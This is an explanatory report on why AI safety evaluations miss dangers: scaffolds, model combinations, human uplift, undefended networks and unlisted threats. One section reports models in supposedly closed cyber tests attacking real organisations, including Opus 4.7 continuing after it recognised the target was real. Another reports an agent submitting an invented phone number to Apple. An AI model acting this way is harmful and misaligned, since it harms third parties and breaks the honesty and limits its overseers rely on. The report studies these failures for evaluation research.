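Studies of agents with more realistic tools have found larger effects. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested the same models with and without harnesses for scientific work. Some harnesses made a model comply with more harmful requests, while others made little difference or reduced compliance. The increases were clearest under an attack that adapted to the model's replies. It succeeded on 2 per cent of requests to GPT-5.5 without a harness, and on 38 to 60 per cent with one.

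The model still matters. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that the same task could lead to harm under one harness but not another, particularly with stronger models. But it also found that two equally competent models in the same harness differed by 39 points in how often attacks succeeded, a difference that a tester who varied only the harness would have missed.

### Capability scores depend on the scaffold too

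ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from a Provider Adapter harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

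Those two scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is still large at the same level. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the adapter, and at high effort it scored 54.8 and 99.9 per cent. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, higher than its best result in the Standard harness. The best run in the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

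ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so its score is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapter score shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. This score is usually more important for judging danger, because a skilled person misusing the model has no reason to choose the weaker setup.

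OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave Astra's result as 99.9 per cent. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared that figure with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness, which is still a very large gain.

ARC-AGI-3 might be an unusual case, since its games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested scaffolds on a benchmark of more ordinary assistant tasks, which involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models through three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one wrote a full plan before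 carrying it out.

The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where accuracy was 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the three-role scaffold. This 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault at the provider, and falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this held among Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for the strongest model.

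The scaffolds did not all have the same tools, so the 28-point difference is not purely an effect of how they organised the work. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical estimates, Opus made similar gains over ReAct with either of the other scaffolds, so the tools may explain a good part of the difference. Either way, someone relying on the ReAct score alone would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

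### What changes after the test

Capability overhang, where a model has abilities that nobody has noticed yet, has also occurred since GPT-3. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol when it looked into the model's poor results on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game repeatedly from an incomplete record.

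OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product already used both settings, so users had access to an ability that the official benchmark did not capture.

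Somebody may also build a better scaffold a month after release, or connect the model to a new database or laboratory machine. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that the company that trained the model neither develops nor controls most of its scaffolds. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the model when a new tool makes the model more dangerous.

Access to other models can also change what people can do with a tested model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied a misuser who divides a harmful task between two models. The misuser gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong, well-behaved model and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weaker model with poor safeguards. Across several kinds of harmful output, the pair succeeded much more often than either model alone.

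Standard refusal tests would not reveal this. The strong model never receives a harmful request and never gives a harmful answer, so it could pass any number of prompts and still supply the part that the misuser could not get elsewhere. Making it refuse more often is a poor remedy, since the innocent-looking parts are also what ordinary users ask for. The researchers recommend that red-teaming cover combinations of models. Testers would also need a baseline, because a misuser might be able to get the difficult parts from a textbook or a human expert. (Large groups of interacting agents raise further problems, which come later.)

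### Testing the system and testing again

Evaluators can test the whole system as well as the model, and repeat the tests whenever either changes. This works well for a product with a fixed design. If a bank uses one model with one scaffold and four tools, it can test that configuration, and it will know when an update is due. The bank is then testing the same software it uses, although human users and its other defences also affect the outcome.

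For a general-purpose model, the number of configurations grows faster than anyone can test them. Five scaffolds, four sets of tools, and safeguards switched on or off already make 40 configurations, and a sixth scaffold adds eight more. In Gringras's study, adding one scaffold would have required another 15,702 runs, and replacing one model with its successor another 10,468. Combining models increases the number further, since 50 models can form 1,225 pairs even without scaffolds.

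Researchers already leave gaps in their testing because of the cost. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested six models on agent harnesses, running each of 128 cases three times. It covered 14 of the 18 combinations of model and harness, which still took 5,376 runs. Starace had planned to use the models' reasoning modes but turned those modes off to stay within budget, then ran out of credit for Anthropic's models during the study.

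Testers can save money by looking for fragile results before testing everything. Starace suggests running a benchmark on at least one alternative scaffold, since a large change in the score would show that the original result depended heavily on the scaffold. Gringras recommends including a scaffold that breaks tasks into pieces, which he rates as medium cost, and tracing whether important instructions reach every call to the model, which he rates as low cost. He discovered the missing answer options by tracing 450 runs, a tiny fraction of the main study.

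If models kept the same ranking across scaffolds, testers could compare them without testing every configuration. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds, in which rankings stayed stable even though scores became harder to predict. Stable rankings help someone choosing between models, but are less useful to a developer who must decide whether one model has crossed a danger threshold. Rankings may not stay stable on safety tests. On Gringras's sycophancy items, Opus 4.6 ranked first of five models with direct access and third under map-reduce.

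Retesting also depends on someone noticing that a configuration has changed. A developer knows when it updates its own model or product and can budget time and money for new tests. But it may never learn that a customer has given the model a new tool, or that someone misusing the model has paired it with another company's latest release.

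## The people and defences a model meets in use

Even if a bank tests its exact combination of model, scaffold and tools, the test leaves out the people who will use it and the defences around whatever they might attack. The same output, with the same test score, can have very different effects depending on both. Instructions for growing cells are of little use to someone who can't tell healthy cells from contaminated ones, while a trained biologist may need only one missing detail. A working exploit does nothing to a company that has installed the security update, but may ruin one that hasn't.

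A test of the model alone cannot measure a user's knowledge or a target's defences, because these are facts about people and organisations. Some researchers have therefore given models to people and recorded what those people managed to do.

### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this question, run between June and August 2025.

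The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They gave everyone four hours of training in using models, then randomly split them into two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous content. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked.

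Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence was three tasks in which participants kept human cells alive and growing, assembled two specified pieces of DNA, and produced a virus that laboratories use as a harmless carrier for genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

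Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either. Cell culture came closest to one, with 68.8 per cent succeeding with models and 55.3 per cent without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was larger, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and statistically significant. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

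Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, although they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

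### What the laboratory trial supports

The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on these novices, but poor evidence that there was no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

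The trial's results still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to the METR post by one of the trial's co-authors. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey in which 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the results in advance. They predicted success rates on the core sequence of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them.

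The models' answers partly explain the result. They gave usable instructions for cell culture but often included wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. How people used the models also mattered. A novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a photograph to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

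The result doesn't apply to current models or to other users. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The trial can't refute that judgement, because the model was released more than a year after the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. They also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real misuser would have to obtain. But a real misuser might have more than 156 hours, a trained accomplice or a better scaffold.

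A study by another team shows how much the task matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, but had them answer questions and solve coding problems on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The study was small, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the coding problems, but the interval around its estimate (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1. A novice can answer a written question by passing on what the model says, whereas growing cells also takes hands-on practice.

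Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. People could therefore achieve more with the same models by learning to use them better.

### Patients and chatbots

A larger trial measured how much of a model's ability is lost when an ordinary person uses it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written cases from a set of ten and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

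When the researchers gave the models the full case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were less than 34.5 and 44.2 per cent. These people chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

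The transcripts show that information was lost at two stages. People often left out symptoms, and the models named a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. People then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. On average, the loss was about 26 percentage points at the first stage and at least 34 at the second.

The models also contributed to the second loss. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and users had to choose among them. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and people named only 1.33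 conditions on average.

Tests without human users did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while people using it scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also had another model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did well on different cases from real people.

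The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are now about two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether patients would benefit. The cases described common illnesses, and the participants were not frightened or in pain.

### Networks without defenders

In cybersecurity, a model's success depends on the target's defences as well as on the user. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the simulated company network that the model took over had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. In a well-defended company, an alert could lead staff to disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password, and the attacker would have to start again.

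Even a small chance of detection at each step greatly reduces an attacker's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders had a 5 per cent chance of catching and removing the attacker at each of the simulation's 32 steps, independently of the others. An attacker who could perform every step perfectly would then finish only 19 per cent of the time. If the chance of detection were 10 per cent per step, the attacker would finish only 3 per cent of the time. A real model might do better by working more quietly, but a simulation without alert penalties does not reward this.

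AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could on its own attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Many organisations have weak defences, so this conclusion is not reassuring. AISI urged organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs.

AISI also expects undefended simulations to become less useful as models improve, because the strongest models will all complete them easily. It plans to build simulations with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and staff or systems that respond in real time. In July 2026, AISI reported that its simulations still lacked defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts.

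Others have begun to test models against defences. In September 2026, the American consultancy Booz Allen had models attack a defended network, starting with initial access and aiming for full administrative control. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm scored the models from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than from their own claims. Only Claude Mythos succeeded. This makes it less likely that such defences would stop every current model, although sensors that record an intrusion are a lesser obstacle than staff who respond to it.

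Defences also change, partly because defenders can use the same models. AISI engineers spent two weeks using several models to look for faults in a staging copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed one in its cloud setup that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A model's ability to find such faults can therefore make an attack more or less likely to succeed, depending on whether attackers or defenders use it first.

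### Errors in both directions

Testing a model alone can overstate its danger, for example when it answers questions that its users can't ask properly or breaks into a network that nobody is guarding. It can also understate the danger. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A person who helped the model past that part might have got a very different result.

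Developers can't apply one standard correction for the difference between how a model performs alone and how people perform with it. Bean and colleagues found that people using a model named relevant conditions less than half as often as the model did alone, while Zhang and colleagues found that some novices with models beat experts. The size of the correction depends on the user, the task and the target, so a threat model has to specify all three.

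### Measuring the person and the model together

The most direct remedy is an uplift study. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that such a study include three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Its main measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people alone

A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that people do five times as well with the model as without it. The paper also defines a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with the model by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the synergy ratio for naming conditions was below 0.37, so people using the model did less than 37% as well as the model alone.

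The paper also recommends that when researchers find no significant uplift, they test whether they can rule out an effect large enough to matter. For the core sequence in Hong and colleagues' trial, U was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval excludes a fivefold uplift, the paper's example of a worrying effect, but includes a doubling.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio U is infinite even if only one person succeeds with it. The paper treats this as a sign that the model gives people a new ability, but in a small trial it could also be luck. If none of 76 unassisted people succeed, the rule of three still allows a true success rate of nearly 4 per cent.

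Uplift studies also use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks, such as working with the harmless virus in the laboratory trial. Researchers can check whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on another, but not whether it predicts success with a real weapon.

The other problem is time. The laboratory trial needed four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It also cost $1.9 million, but its co-author at METR considers money a smaller obstacle than finding capable staff, since LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, cost about $2.9 million. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still accurate. That only works if developers can tighten safeguards after release, so it offers little protection once a company has published a model's weights. Trials of whether models help teams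 of experts design new weapons would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests saving time by estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a statistical relationship fitted to earlier trials. This estimate may be unreliable, because Bean and colleagues found that exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models in their study. Records of past conversations can help predict how often a model will misbehave, but they usually don't show what the user did with the answer.

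### Trying the task in the real world

Another approach is to give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an "open-world evaluation" in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, and researchers judge the result by reading the agent's logs closely. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train for any precisely specified task, and understate it because small obstacles and low budgets stop agents that could otherwise succeed.

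For their first test, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the software, host a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and pass a review the researchers did not control. It submitted the app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. A benchmark might have counted all five as failures by the agent. The logs also showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. Apple's review, a defence of sorts, let this through, along with a sound switch that did nothing. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because spammers might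 soon use agents to submit apps in bulk.

The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Other open-world evaluations have cost much more. One in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, cost about $20,000.

At these prices, researchers usually run a task only once or a few times, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed and can't be used to rank models reliably. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved on its own, and that nobody can exactly repeat a test after the websites it uses have changed.

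The approach is also hard to extend to the dangers that worry governments most. Publishing a breathing app harms nobody, but researchers can't let an agent try to make a weapon or break into a company without its consent. AISI plans to track how models perform in penetration tests of real systems, in which organisations arrange attacks on their own defences.

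## Dangers nobody thought to test for

Uplift studies, defended networks and open-world tasks make testing more realistic, but somebody first has to decide which dangers to test for. Testers will usually miss a danger that isn't in the plan, because they are looking for something else.

### From a list of threats to a list of tests

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, then design proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the harmful tasks. They try to get the model to do these proxy tasks. If it succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release.

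Evaluators write each test for a threat on their list. If the list includes a criminal who uses a model to break into a payment system, they might write tasks about finding software flaws. If it leaves out a dishonest employee who already has a password, they write no tasks about that threat, and the results look just as complete. Running the existing tests with better tools or more attempts does not test for the missing threat.

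Suppose a model is dangerous in exactly one way. If there is an 80 per cent chance that this danger is on the evaluators' list of dangers to test for, and their tests detect 90 per cent of listed dangers, they have a 72 per cent chance of catching it. Perfect tests would raise this to 80 per cent, and only a more complete list could raise it further. Evaluators can estimate how well their tests detect a listed danger by running them on a positive control, a model known to have that danger, but they have no similar way to measure how many dangers the list omits.

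Evaluators can also test for a known danger but overlook one of the ways a model could cause it. Failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if a model would need to be able to do that task to cause the harm. If there is another way, a model might fail the task and still be dangerous.

### Three ways to miss a danger

Evaluators can miss a danger for three reasons.

- Nobody has conceived of it. There can be no current example, but in their other paper of 2024, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot a biological threat that people have missed.
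- Somebody has described it, but the evaluators left it out of their plan. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o without a specific test for sycophancy, a fault that researchers had already described.
- The evaluators tested under a false assumption. For example, they might conclude that a model can't write malware when a filter that they thought was off had blocked its answers.

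These mistakes need different remedies. Only exploration can uncover a danger that nobody has imagined. Evaluators can avoid overlooking known dangers by comparing their plan with published lists of them and recording why they left any out. They can test their assumptions directly, for instance by trying to reach the internet from a machine that is supposed to be isolated.

Some omissions follow a pattern. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as helping to make weapons or automating AI research. The frameworks also cover some tendencies in how a model behaves, but are less systematic about what it is connected to and where people use it.

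### Human misusers and autonomous models

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to show that their list of dangers is complete enough to cover human misuse. The list needs to include only the routes to harm that misusers would find. As with elicitation, evaluators can more plausibly outdo an amateur than a state agency. Barnett and Thiergart suggest such an agency may find it easier to pursue its goals directly than to draw the necessary abilities out of a model, unless the model offers something new or much cheaper.

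For models that act on their own, they think nobody can currently justify claiming that the list is complete enough. It would need to include every route the model could find, and a model may find routes that no evaluator has considered because it learns from far more varied material than any person does. If models also take over much of AI research, evaluators may not understand the newest models well enough to know which abilities to test.

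The difference between misuse and autonomy is less sharp than this suggests, because a criminal can ask a model to propose a route. As models get better at finding routes, a list based on what human misusers would think of also becomes less reliable.

Evaluators may not have to imagine every route, though, if the routes have something in common. To cause a large disaster on its own, a model would almost certainly need to carry out long tasks without help, and probably to gain access to computers and avoid being shut down. If it can't do these things, that rules out many routes at once, including some nobody has thought of. Developers use a similar idea in their safety plans when they test for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones. If a model shows a precursor, the developer stops until it has added precautions.

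Testing for a precursor works only if the dangerous ability depends on it and the precursor appears early enough for evaluators to notice. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door, but they know of no good way to establish such an order in general. For example, a model that can talk an employee into giving it access may not need to be good at hacking. Two abilities with a common cause might also appear together, and a better elicitation method could bring out both at once.

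The argument from shared prerequisites is convincing for weak models, because a model that loses track after ten steps will not carry out any month-long plan. The argument is much less reassuring for the strongest models of 2026, which already have some of the prerequisites, judging by Mythos Preview's results on AISI's simulated network. Once a model has the prerequisites, evaluators have to ask what it could do with them, which again requires a list of possible routes to harm.

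### Tests that were not closed

In 2026, models from several developers got into the systems of real organisations during tests that the developers believed were closed off from the internet. The first of these cases were found after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July, in which its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations in total.

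In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing firm, provided the environment. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one scenario, Irregular had also invented a company name that matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks such names but missed this site, which was not widely known.

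The three Claude models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 got into the same organisation in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised, in its written reasoning, that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model compromised one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three isolated incidents, though it notes that only the newest model stopped.

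Irregular told the other affected developers in late July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website in the same way. Meta confirmed a case that week, after a press report. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reported that Meta also promised a full retrospective.

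Google's cases became public only in September, again after a press report. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, said that the model stopped each time and that Google had made sure the companies knew. Google thought it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

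Irregular traces all the disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three. The Record criticised Irregular's post for not giving the total number of incidents. Irregular says different models attacked the same real website, so adding up the developers' figures could count some victims more than once.

Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed them either. The incidents occurred in about one in every 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of finding one. Irregular says the incidents usually happened late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and that most monitoring software is little help because it also flags the attacks a model is supposed to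 make.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That is a fair account of how the models got onto the internet, since they used an open connection after being told there wasn't one. It explains the behaviour of Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept going after recognising that the target was real.

This danger could have been foreseen. Shevlane and colleagues had named harm during evaluation as a hazard in 2023. The developers also knew that their models could hack, since they were testing that ability, and the attacks needed only basic skills. But the people planning these tests had not fully accounted for the hazard. Anthropic acknowledges that a test containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk, and that it needs to change how it models such threats. The immediate problem was a false assumption about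 the internet connection, which careful checks before the tests could have exposed.

Real attackers use the internet, so a test that cuts off access may understate what a model can do. In July, AISI gave models internet access so that they could download tools. Its prompt said which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

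### Finding more of the missing dangers

One way to find overlooked dangers is exploratory testing, in which people look for surprising behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. Anthropic plans to do more of this by continuously checking test transcripts for anything unexpected. Ziosi and colleagues describe several structured methods that evaluators can also borrow from older industries. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team goes through a design asking what would happen if there were none of something, or more or less of it than intended. A team studying a closed test this way would soon ask what a model would do with more network access than planned, though that question is easy to think of in hindsight. Ziosi and colleagues caution that these methods can work poorly for general-purpose models, because engineers developed them for systems with clear boundaries and predictable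 behaviour.

Reporting incidents helps other companies look for the same problem. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI had published one, although the causes differed. Other testers can learn from a failed barrier even if the model stops by itself, a benefit Google overlooked in concluding that it had nothing to announce. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of the most capable models.

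Public databases of AI incidents are useful for the same reason, but they give a poor picture of which dangers matter most. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many depend on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attracted attention over those that were most likely or most severe. The databases also can't include anything that hasn't happened yet.

Consulting a wider range of people could reveal threats that a company's own staff would miss. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard that, in its example of self-driving cars, lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the people to consider. Many frameworks recommend involving such people, but methods for doing so remain limited and organisations make little use of them. Published lists of risks also help people from different fields share what they know, though a long and tidy list can look complete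 when it isn't.

To guard against false assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For Irregular's tests, someone would have had to write down that the machines could not reach the internet and justify that claim. Irregular now plans to agree on each test's assumptions more clearly with its customers, and to recheck invented names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching website since the previous run.

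Barnett and Thiergart go much further than a written list, suggesting that regulators could stop development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They think nobody can currently justify the assumption of complete coverage for autonomous models, so a strict version of the rule could halt work on any model capable enough for the assumption to matter. Developers could adopt the written list without accepting that rule, but they still couldn't list assumptions they didn't know they were making.

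All these methods can show that a list of threats was incomplete by adding to it, but a search that adds nothing does not show that the list is complete. One might try to estimate how many threats are missing by having two teams work separately and applying a method that ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. They multiply the sizes of two catches and divide by the number of fish caught both times. If one team lists 20 threats and the other lists 15, with 10 on both lists, this gives an estimate of 30 threats. The teams have found 25 different ones between them, so about five would be missing.

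The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to think of. But people with similar training tend to think of the same threats. If 14 of the second team's 15 threats were also on the first team's list, the estimate would fall to about 21, the number the two teams would have found between them, so the list would look complete. A threat that neither team could imagine would not affect the calculation.

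## Abilities and behaviours that appear with scale or among many agents

Testing for more threats does not help if the model under test can't show the danger yet. A small model may fail a task that its larger successor does easily. Further training may change a model's behaviour in areas nobody meant to change, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among a thousand others. Tests of the smaller model, the earlier version or the lone agent miss these differences, but the causes vary, and so does what testers can do about them.

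### From small models to large ones

Developers train small models before an expensive large one, partly to forecast what the large one will do. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to treat these forecasts as warnings, so that they could delay a training run, change the training method or settle for a smaller model.

These forecasts work well for a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Particular abilities are harder to forecast, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got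 80 per cent.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend among the smaller models.

Performance trends can even reverse as models grow. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) took eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse, and tested models trained with five times as much computing power. On six of the tasks, performance fell and then rose again. The researchers suggested that such tasks contain an easier, distracting task, which medium-sized models have learned to do and only large models can ignore.

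### How much of the jump comes from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the abruptness comes from how researchers score the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When the three researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by scoring the models more harshly.

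A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model completes each one independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then p^20. Suppose also that each new model's p is five percentage points higher than the last model's.

| Success at each step (p) | Success on the whole task (p^20) | Chance that 50 attempts all fail |
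|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 96% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 85% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 56% |
| 85% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 36% | below 0.1% |

A tester who recorded only whole-task success would more likely than not see 50 failures from each of the first three models. Three models later, more than a third of attempts would succeed. A tester who recorded success at each step would have seen the results follow a straight line across all the models, and could have predicted the later successes.

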